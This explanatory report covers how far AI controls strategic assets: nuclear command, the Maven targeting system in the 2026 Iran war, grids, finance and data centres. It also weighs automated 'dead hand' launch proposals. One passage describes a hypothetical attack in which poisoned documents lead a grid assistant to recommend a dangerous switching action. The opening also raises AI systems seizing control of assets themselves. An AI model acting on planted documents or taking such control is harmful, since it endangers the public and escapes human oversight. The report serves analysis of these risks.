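# AI control of strategic national assets and its implications for national security

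## What strategic assets are and how far AI already runs them

Strategic national assets are the forces, systems and stores of wealth that a state cannot lose without grave harm, such as nuclear weapons and the network that commands them, military intelligence, the power grid and the treasury. AI control of these assets means that automated systems hold some of the authority over them that officers, officials or engineers used to hold. A government may hand over this authority on purpose, or staff may rely on a system for so long that nobody can work without it. An AI system might also take control on its own, or the people and companies who command the AI might use it to gain control of the assets. Governments pursue automation because it promises earlier warning and faster action with fewer people, but it may leave nobody able to stop a mistake in a crisis.

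How far AI already controls strategic assets depends on how one defines "strategic asset" and "control", and people use both terms loosely.

### What counts as a strategic asset

Definitions of strategic assets usually start from American law. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, enacted in October 2001, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress's accompanying findings name telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transport.

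A definition based on consequences is hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces official attempts to list what qualifies. The Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. A separate, classified priority list held 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of which officials put in the top tier. Federal policy has since shifted some of its focus from individual assets to functions, such as keeping electricity flowing regardless of which substation fails.

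A bigger gap in the legal definition, for this subject, is that it covers incapacity and destruction but not misuse. A missile force can fall under the wrong commander's control without being incapacitated or destroyed. A strategic asset here therefore means a force, system or resource whose loss *or misuse* would gravely harm a state's security. Critical infrastructure keeps its narrower, civil meaning, which covers power, water, communications, transport and similar systems.

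That gives five classes of asset: nuclear forces and the sensors that warn of attack; conventional military command and intelligence; critical infrastructure; the state's money and its administration; and data centres and the AI models that run in them. The last class is included because the other four increasingly depend on it.

### Four levels of authority

Control is a matter of degree. A system can *inform*, gathering and sorting information for a person who decides what to do. It can *recommend* an action that a person must approve. It can *act unless stopped*, giving a person a set time to object. Or it can *act alone*. Cutting off customers in an emergency, a long-standing job on the power grid, illustrates all four.

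A power grid has to supply as much power as its users draw, second by second. When a large power station goes offline, the other generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 cycles a second (60 in North America). If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to protect themselves, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole grid. Cutting off some customers early keeps the power on for the rest.

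When a power grid runs short of supply and its frequency falls, software can play one of four roles in cutting demand. It can inform, showing the control room the frequency and the size of the shortfall while the engineer on duty picks the districts to cut. It can recommend a list, say four suburbs and an aluminium smelter, and wait for the engineer to approve it. It can act unless stopped, showing the same list and opening the switches after thirty seconds unless the engineer cancels. Or it can act alone, opening the switches and telling the engineer afterwards.

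Engineers decided decades ago to let grid protection equipment act without human approval, because a grid can collapse in seconds. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect their circuits when it crosses a threshold. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the almost simultaneous loss of a gas plant and an offshore wind farm, the frequency in Great Britain fell to 48.8 cycles a second, and the relays cut off about a million customers without any decision by control room staff. Engineers restored power within the hour.

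These relays are not intelligent, yet they hold the highest level of authority. Few people object, with good reason. Engineers chose the threshold and the circuits in advance, and a wrong cut leaves a district without power for an hour. So besides the level of authority, it also matters how wide a choice the system has and whether anyone can undo what it does. A system that acts alone also may not act well. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed on 28 April 2025, the same kind of relay fired as designed, but the system still collapsed because the problem began as excess voltage, which cutting demand does not fix.

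### How a nuclear order travels

Nuclear command and control, often called NC3, is the sensors, communications, people and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The American system is the best documented. It must meet what *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls the "always/never" requirement: a presidential order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two demands conflict, because anything that makes launch easier also makes a wrongful launch easier.

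Missile warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the exhaust of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile through the middle of its flight.

In the next stage, assessment, computers collate the data and officers judge whether North America or an ally is under attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the main safeguard at this stage, called dual phenomenology, which requires evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A fault that affects only one kind of sensor should then not be enough to convince anyone of an attack.

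If the warning holds up, duty officers connect the president to a conference with senior advisers, including the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in Omaha that directs the nuclear forces. They discuss options that planners prepared long before, but only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes, and detection and assessment have already used some of that time.

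Staff then encode the decision as an Emergency Action Message and send it by several routes to missile silos, bombers and submarines. If ground command centres are destroyed, aircraft can relay it. Launch crews check that the message is genuine before carrying it out. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together.

Detection, collation, transmission and flight have been largely automatic for two generations. In the late 1950s the United States linked its air defence radars to command centres through SAGE, one of the first computer networks. Missile warning radars followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s. The Emergency Rocket Communications System was a missile that would broadcast launch codes in flight if leaders had no other way to send them (Cortino and Murphy). After launch, a missile steers itself by inertial navigation, which involves no machine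 learning. Between detection and flight, people judge the warning, decide whether to launch, check the order and turn the keys.

It is therefore more useful to ask whether software is starting to make the judgments that lead to a launch decision than whether a computer will launch the missiles. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision. Read strictly, the word "informing" extends that promise beyond the launch to the assessment of warning.

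### AI in nuclear forces

AI currently plays a mostly peripheral role in the nuclear forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the American defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They noted that some nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of the nuclear command network.

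This is a judgement by informed outsiders about priorities, and a secret programme would not show up in it. But it fits the most detailed public inventory, which Saalman (2026) compiled from open sources in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The firmest US entries concern the weapons laboratories, where AI helps with simulation, design and stockpile maintenance. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, for work that included nuclear security. The Air Force also lists communications terminals and the president's voice conferencing among the systems that could use AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making",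 which describes a plan for AI to inform decisions and perhaps make recommendations.

AI software that the Pentagon buys for conventional war could reach nuclear command through shared data and networks, even if nobody intended to put it there. Some of the radars that warn of a nuclear attack also serve missile defence, and according to the Congressional Research Service, officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems.

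The table below draws on Saalman's survey for the United States, China and India, which she compares. She does not cover Russia, so the last row, on Russia, has less detail.

| Country | Who can order nuclear use | Better-documented AI uses | Inferred or possible AI uses | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Laboratory simulation and stockpile work; AI pilots in test aircraft | Command terminals; B-52 mission planning and maintenance | Human "in the loop" (2022); human control over nuclear use, jointly with China (2024); no new posture review in 2025 |
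| China | Central Military Commission, probably straight to the launch units | Military contracts for satellite image analysis and decision tools | Missile guidance; hypersonic gliders; decision aids in bombers | Joint statement with the United States (2024); human control of "relevant weapons systems" (2025) |
| India | A Political Council under the prime minister | Missile production, including nuclear-capable types | Data fusion in Rafale jets; ship management, including nuclear vessels | Human judgement over autonomous weapons (2025); nothing specific to nuclear use |
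| Russia | The president | Very little in public | Navigation of the Poseidon nuclear torpedo | No pledge to match China's when China made it in 2024 |

Much of the evidence for the inferred uses is weaker than it looks. Saalman writes only that AI is "thought to" enhance a system, or that it "would" enhance it. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, is a candidate because it is supposed to hit moving ships and pattern recognition would help with that. This is a good reason to investigate the missile, but nobody has published what is inside it. Contracts are better evidence. In 2020 Chinese military units and state aerospace institutes ordered software for analysing images, combining data from several sources and positioning satellites. In 2022 China put AI on its Jilin-1 observation satellite, with a reported precision of 95 per cent in picking out small objects. These uses only provide information,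 but they could still matter a great deal to an adversary whose missiles survive by hiding. Saalman reports that Chinese scholars have the same worry about American AI, which they fear will find the mobile launchers on which China's and Russia's ability to retaliate depends.

The ranking of countries also needs some caution, since the United States appears furthest ahead partly because it publishes the most. India's official papers on military AI mostly discuss borders and terrorism. A 2022 survey from its defence ministry covers a wide range of AI applications but never uses the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys have declined to discuss the subject with Saalman. One of the few firm facts comes from the head of a defence laboratory, who said in February 2025 that it used AI to streamline the production of missiles such as the Agni and the Prithvi, a manufacturing use far removed from command.

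China's public position has also changed. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, China's white paper on arms control returned to the vaguer phrase "relevant weapons systems". The text doesn't show whether this is a retreat or merely a drafting habit.

Outsiders know of Russia's Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for passing on a launch order if the leadership is dead, and its Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Poseidon had run on its own reactor in a test. It is meant to cross an ocean underwater, where radio hardly reaches, so it must steer itself for most of the way. Neither system is evidence that Russia uses modern AI in nuclear command, and any ranking of Russia against the other three on this point is largely guesswork.

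### AI in conventional command: the war with Iran

AI has gone much further in conventional command and intelligence, and the war with Iran is the main evidence. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, American staffs used the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to spot objects in drone video.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes in detail how the system works. Maven combines feeds from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. At Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it had 179 data sources in 2024. Image recognition models find possible targets and put a yellow box around each. When the operator selects one, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other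 weapons that could strike it. The operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, choose one, order the attack and watch the result. Analysts use large language models, AI systems trained on huge bodies of text, to ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The model in that role up to the spring of 2026 was Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over the company's terms of use.

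Maven recommends strikes, and a person orders them. But it makes recommendations at several successive steps: which objects to examine, which of them matter most, and which weapons to use against them. By the time an officer approves anything, the software has already filtered what that officer sees.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly that the campaign in Iran used Maven to conduct strike missions on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials also said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his staff used advanced AI tools and insisted that humans would "always make final decisions on what to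 shoot", but DefenseScoop noted that he named no system. The evidence for Claude's part in the campaign comes from press reports, not on-the-record statements.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but many teams worked in parallel, so the average does not measure how long any one officer looked at a target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the time available for review was "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an Army corps using Maven in exercises did with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003, which means that about 1,980 fewer people see the evidence before a strike.

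Pentagon users used about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, on one day of the campaign, and peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent. These figures measure the volume of text, so they don't show what the models were used for. Summarising a stack of supply reports can use as many tokens as drafting a strike plan, and the Pentagon declined to tell Breaking Defense what in particular the tools had produced.

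At least one benefit is easy to believe. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, said AI had cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. The AI only informs the pilot, who still decides how to respond to a threat such as a missile battery but now learns of it in time.

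The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Breaking Defense reports 175 or more. Officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible, and press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November 2026. There is strong evidence that the intelligence was outdated, but the software's role remains unknown. It may have proposed the school as a target, or merely passed along an old entry faster than anyone could check it. The case therefore does not yet support the conclusions that either critics or defenders of Maven would like to draw from it.

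The system also played no part in judging whether thousands of strikes would achieve what Washington wanted. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted, while Iran kept fighting. Feldstein argues that leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. People made that mistake, though a tool that produces so many targets may well have encouraged it.

Israel has also for years used systems named Gospel and Lavender to generate target recommendations. AI has more authority when decisions must be made in seconds or when the system is being tested. American diplomats at the United Nations have listed weapons with autonomous functions, including the close-in guns that protect ships, air defence systems and loitering munitions. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force sat in a modified F-16 while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour, within 1,000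 feet of a jet with a human pilot. The Air Force plans further tests in which a pilot on board monitors the system, so the AI would in effect act unless the pilot stopped it.

Adoption among ordinary staff is uneven. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolates to roughly 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent budget programme. But two other uses, ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties, were still proposals when CSET looked at them. Much of the necessary data sat in individual units' PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets, which was a bigger obstacle than software.

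### Power, water, communications and transport

Civil infrastructure reverses the pattern. Simple automation acts alone everywhere, and AI in the modern sense mostly informs.

The computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, valves and switches are called operational technology. They adjust power stations every few seconds to match demand, maintain the pressure in water mains and reroute telephone traffic around a broken cable. They also run metro trains without drivers in Copenhagen and on several Paris lines. Nobody approves each action individually. These computers follow fixed rules that engineers can read, which is the main difference between them and systems that learned their behaviour from data.

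AI has entered the control room through forecasting. Britain's grid operator uses machine learning to predict solar output from satellite images of clouds. California's grid operator began a pilot in 2025 in which a language model reads reports of equipment outages, a task engineers had done by hand. Both systems provide information to engineers, who still operate the grid themselves, though an error in either system can mislead them.

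Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, argue that infrastructure companies are adopting the newest AI faster than they are learning to check it. Their main example is a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker feeds corrupted documents to a grid assistant, the assistant recommends a plausible but dangerous switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The scenario shows how software that only makes recommendations can lead to an action that no competent person wanted.

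They also describe "shadow AI", in which staff use a public chatbot to troubleshoot a fault or write control code without telling anyone. This makes any inventory an undercount. Because private companies own much of the infrastructure in countries like the United States, a government may not know how much authority AI has in a given water utility, and the utility's managers may not know either.

### State money and administration

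Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, is the best-known case among financial assets. Its managers use Claude widely for research, monitoring portfolio companies and writing code, and by their own estimate this saves about a fifth of staff time. In this work, the software gives analysts information and at most recommendations. The estimate is not evidence that a model decides where the country's savings go.

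Announcements about AI in public administration have been bolder. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement, and promised that it would take over awarding government tenders and rid them of corruption. Its documented role is more modest. Diella began that year as an assistant on the state's online portal, where it helped citizens obtain documents. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it functions. If Diella awarded contracts with nobody reviewing them, it would be deciding alone who receives public money. Rama's announcement set that as a goal and left open who would check the results.

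The United Arab Emirates has a broader programme, which also consists largely of plans. In June 2025 its government said that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, a role in which it would only make recommendations. The government has also announced plans to deliver public services through AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These agents would have more control over routine decisions than an adviser does, acting unless stopped if an official sees each case before it takes effect, and acting alone otherwise.

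Such authority is not new, however. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency let a computer compare benefit records with averaged tax data and issue demands for repayment. The method was unlawful, and over about four years the scheme issued false debts to hundreds of thousands of people. The system used only school-level arithmetic. Like the grid relays, it got its power from the authority officials had given it, but here a wrong result took years to undo.

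### Data centres and AI models

AI helps to run the data centres that house it. Google reported in 2018 that it had let a machine learning system directly control the cooling in some of its data centres, within limits that engineers set, and that operators could still take over. This is a clear, documented case of AI acting unless a person stops it, although the worst likely outcome was an overheated room.

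Software development matters more. At many technology companies, AI coding agents now do most of the work, supervised by human engineers, according to CSIS. It is unclear whether this extends to Maven's own code. Neither the government nor its contractors have said so outright, though Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has praised Claude's usefulness for coding. An agent that writes code for a command system has no authority over any strike, but its code shapes what every later user sees, and the engineer who reviews that code has to catch any errors.

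The models themselves have also become assets. Claude was the first of the most capable models to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and for some time the only one. When the government decided in 2026 to stop using it, Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily replace it, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. Stanley told the audience that heard his figures on Iran that his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but whether the department could keep up with its own demand for computing power.

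## The case for giving machines more authority

The main argument for giving machines more authority over strategic assets is that people may respond too slowly to an attack. A missile or cyberattack can arrive before leaders understand what is happening, let alone agree on a response. An enemy who knows this may strike first, hoping to kill or isolate the leadership before it can order retaliation. If rivals automate, a country that keeps a person at every step becomes the slowest to respond and therefore the most tempting target. On this view, a machine that carries out orders given in advance lets leaders keep control when events move too fast for them to decide in the moment.

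Some engineers have also argued that a machine's assessment would be better than a person's. Ryabikhin (2019) recounts in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the designers of the Soviet missile warning satellites dropped a channel that would have let an operator assess the picture by eye. They reasoned that leading specialists had written and checked the algorithm, while the operator on shift had less training and was subject to emotion. The operator could still use a separate line to dispute an automatic warning.

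### How many minutes a president has

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known version of the argument in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. Lowther and McGiffin also quote a RAND Corporation engineer who thought that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes between launch and impact.

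The president gets only part of that time to decide. Detection, assessment and the conference come first, and after the decision the order must still reach the crews in time for their missiles to leave the silos before the attack lands. Lowther and McGiffin estimated in 2019 that the president would have at most six minutes to decide, and in a later article they put it at less than ten. By the later estimate, the other steps would take more than 20 minutes of a 30-minute flight.

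The table shows how much depends on that figure. The 20-minute column is based on the published estimates, and the 10-minute column shows what would happen if better technology halved the delay.

| Weapon | Flight time | Left to decide if other steps take 20 minutes | Left to decide if they take 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile | 15 minutes | None | 5 minutes |
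| Hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby | 6 minutes | None | None |

This calculation is crude, since radars would probably detect a missile sooner after launch if it came from a nearby submarine than if it came from Siberia. But it shows that faster warning and communications could double the time the president has to respond to a land-based missile, while leaving the decision with the president. No plausible time saving would be enough against a missile that arrives in six minutes, so the country would have to either let a machine respond or wait until after the explosion.

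Not every new weapon reduces the time available to respond, though. Lowther and McGiffin's list of threats includes stealthy cruise missiles and the Poseidon torpedo, which would need more than a day to cross the Atlantic. The danger is that these weapons go unnoticed, and a faster computer can't respond to an attack that no sensor has detected. Hypersonic gliders are launched on ordinary ballistic missiles, whose exhaust satellites can detect, so the main difficulty is predicting where the gliders will go.

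### An American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president approve a set of responses before any attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They also wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whether or not America chose AI as the solution.

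Their later defence, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), is more specific. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, so a president would have to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack without having practised. Under their plan, a newly elected president would work through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and recommend the earlier choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a choice and authorise the launch itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so.

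They reject any use of general-purpose AI and say that their plan avoids giving AI decision-making authority. The second claim is hard to accept for the automatic mode, in which the president would have chosen the response to a certain attack in advance, but the software would decide whether that attack had happened.

Their main safeguard is to require several algorithms of different design to agree before a warning goes forward, with a person stepping in if they disagree. How much this helps depends on whether the algorithms fail independently. Suppose each of three algorithms has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking a harmless event for an attack. The chance that all three are wrong together is one in a billion if their errors are unrelated, but still one in a thousand if the same faulty data misleads them all. Checking infrared satellites against radar, as the United States does now,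 guards against shared faulty data, but waiting for the radar uses up some of the minutes the system is supposed to save. When the algorithms disagree, the person who steps in has even less time to decide.

Switching to automatic launch in a crisis is also a threat, and there is some evidence on whether the threat would work. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, compare it to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that only the other driver can swerve. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and randomly varied the threat Russia made to keep NATO from helping. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. Threats that relied on an automated launch system had some advantage over explicit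 threats that left the launch to people, but the results were inconsistent across the three samples.

These findings modestly support Lowther and McGiffin, but they come from survey respondents who were in no danger. The country making the threat in the experiment was also the invader. If automation makes threats more believable, it does so for aggressors as well as defenders. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not a reason to build such a system.

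### How Perimeter is reported to work

Russia's Perimeter is the precedent that everyone in this debate cites. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together an early account from Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. As he and others report it, a launch requires the following sequence:

1. The general staff, Russia's highest military body, activates the system in a crisis by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker outside Moscow.
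2. Sensors register nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors.
3. The bunker loses contact with the leadership.
4. The equipment composes a launch order and transmits it to special command rockets up to 600 miles away, while a small team in the bunker carries out certain mechanical steps.
5. The command rockets fire themselves and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles, which can launch without their local crews.

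On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two launches that turned out to be a rehearsal. A command rocket flew from a test site and relayed the launch order to a long-range missile, which took off 40 minutes after the rocket and headed for Kamchatka.

People clearly control the first step, but accounts differ about the fourth. In Blair's account, a team performs procedures in an otherwise automatic process. Schwartz and Horowitz write that launch authority passes to a lower-level official in the bunker, which suggests that the official could refuse. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers on watch, but places them deep under the Ural Mountains, not near Moscow. No public source establishes whether any of these people can stop a launch, which is the most important fact about Perimeter. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed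 in 2011 that the system exists and is on duty, but Ryabikhin notes that its capabilities remain unknown and that reports of AI software at its core are unconfirmed.

Perimeter also solves a different problem from the one that worries Lowther and McGiffin. As described, it waits for nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership, so a false radar track alone could not set it off. Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. The automatic mode of the American proposal would respond to inbound weapons before any had landed, so a sufficiently convincing false warning could set it off.

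The United States, which also feared losing its leaders, relied on officers. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s certain commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A commander may go rogue or make a mistake, but can at least doubt the evidence.

### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

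The Pentagon now makes speed a general rule, though it mostly means that the armed forces should adopt AI quickly. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, as a memorandum on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells his staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not pursue exactly what its users intend.

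The memorandum requires suppliers to be able to get their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and the memorandum lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers". One of seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

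Hegseth's claim about risk is plausible for much of this work. If a new model drafts supply reports badly, staff can go back to the old one. The claim is much less convincing for agents in the kill chain, where 30 days is very little time to discover how a new model fails. The memorandum does not specify what those agents may do without approval. Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University commentary, that the drive to adopt AI amounts to a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. That seems right even if no order transfers authority, because an officer who must approve a hundred machine-made proposals has less say over each one.

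The unclassified text never mentions nuclear weapons, though it has a classified annex. Officers responsible for the nuclear forces have publicly asked for far less than a dead hand. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wants AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. General Cotton wanted to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Both insisted that a person stay in the loop.

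### Where machines should act alone

The argument from speed is strongest in areas far from nuclear launch, such as power grid protection. When a short circuit occurs on a high-voltage line, relays and circuit breakers typically isolate it in about a tenth of a second. A person takes longer than that to react to a flash of light, so nobody could do this job by hand.

A missile skimming the sea at twice the speed of sound covers the last 25 kilometres to a ship in under 40 seconds. The crew may have time to stop a bad engagement but hardly enough to plan the ship's defence, so navies let defensive guns fire automatically once the crew has switched them to that mode. Malicious software can also spread through a network before the analyst on duty has finished reading the first alert, and a program that disconnects infected machines immediately may protect the rest.

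In these cases the speed is necessary, engineers can test the system thousands of times, and a mistake usually does little lasting harm because someone can reconnect a computer or a district. Missile defence fits this description least well of the three, because an interceptor that hits a friendly aircraft does permanent harm. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered. A nuclear launch can hardly ever be tested under real conditions and can never be reversed, so success with relays and network defences is very weak evidence about how machines would handle one.

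Connecting launch to software would also give attackers a new target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who found a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command chose to exploit it during a crisis. These results are good reason both to let software defend those networks at full speed and to keep it from firing the missiles.

### Whether there is any need to hurry

A country has to fire before the enemy's missiles land only if it could not retaliate afterward. The United States keeps part of its arsenal on submarines at sea, which an attack on silos and airfields would not hit. Firing early would let it use its silo missiles before they are destroyed, and perhaps let the president give an order while that is still possible, but it would not stop the warheads already in flight.

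Lowther and McGiffin took this objection seriously enough to list a stronger second-strike force, one that can survive an attack and then retaliate, among the alternatives to their own plan. They agreed that it could deter an attack, but said it would mean accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the arsenal and its command network. They also thought it would require radical changes, such as putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, to a modernisation plan then costed at $494 billion over ten years. The deaths are a weak argument against this alternative, because most of them would happen whether or not America fired first. The damage to the command network is a stronger argument, since submarines are no use if orders can't reach them, but it is also a reason to pay for communications that would survive an attack. In *U.S. Nuclear Command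 and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), Harvey, a former Pentagon nuclear official, wanted much better conferencing, so that a president could consult allies and even adversaries instead of taking what he called a "multiple choice test".

A surprise attack is also less likely than the time budget implies. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Soviet and Russian arsenal, judges that the chance of an unprovoked nuclear strike was minimal even at moments of extreme tension, although Soviet planners prepared for one. When a crisis builds gradually, both sides have time to raise their alert levels, which makes their forces and command systems much harder to destroy.

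A stronger reply from advocates of speed is that submarines may not stay hidden. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point considers whether very advanced AI could detect faint traces of a submarine in the sea, and concludes that AI would also help the side hiding its submarines, for instance by running decoys. If one side learned to find nearly all of the other's submarines, the argument for speed would apply again.

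Another objection is that speed on one side takes time away from the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that AI might make more rational decisions, but warns that racing to build it would leave less time in a crisis and that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that American missile defences could push other rivals the same way, since a state that doubts its missiles will get through has more reason to make sure they are launched.

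Lowther and McGiffin accept that each side puts pressure on the other. Another of their alternatives is to place missiles near an adversary's borders, deliberately shortening its time to respond, until both sides want arms control. They admit that this fails if one power refuses to negotiate. Their best answer to the objection is that one side slowing down does not slow anyone else, and that only an agreement each side could rely on would solve this problem. But the claim that rivals are already automating launch rests on little more than Perimeter, Poseidon and North Korea's declaration, and the wording of that declaration does not establish that a machine would give the order.

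Governments could settle much of this by measuring it. Lowther and McGiffin already want exercises in which the president takes part. These could time every step from detection to launch, with and without AI, and show whether a few more minutes change what a president chooses. Planners could also estimate how many warheads and communication links would survive if the president waited an hour. If enough would survive, there is no case for automatic launch, however short the flight time. If too few would, the decision depends on how often the system would mistake a false warning for a real attack, and the only real-world evidence for that is a small number of past false alarms.

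## The case for AI that advises while people decide

US Strategic Command and many arms control analysts would let AI help with almost every step before a nuclear order, but would give it no part in deciding whether to issue one. They argue that AI can make missile warning more accurate, save leaders time and give them more options, as long as people make every decision to use force. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Cotton assuring the Senate that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton's successor at the command, Richard Correll, has continued to push for new technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*.

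The commanders and the analysts agree on the limit but want somewhat different things from AI. Cotton spoke of "decision advantage", which means deciding better and faster than an adversary. Arms control analysts mostly hope for fewer false alarms and more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February roundtable of more than 60 specialists, where one panellist said that delay can calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. If software cuts an analysis from five minutes to one, the president can use the four minutes saved to think, or can order a launch four minutes sooner. Only the extra thinking time makes anyone safer from a false alarm, and Hays accordingly puts resilience ahead of speed.

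### Where the gains would come from

Much of the nuclear warning system is already automated. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold, then calculates where and when each missile will land. Other software tracks the readiness of American forces and composes the coded launch message once a person has made the decision. AI would mostly add rules learned from data to the ones engineers wrote by hand.

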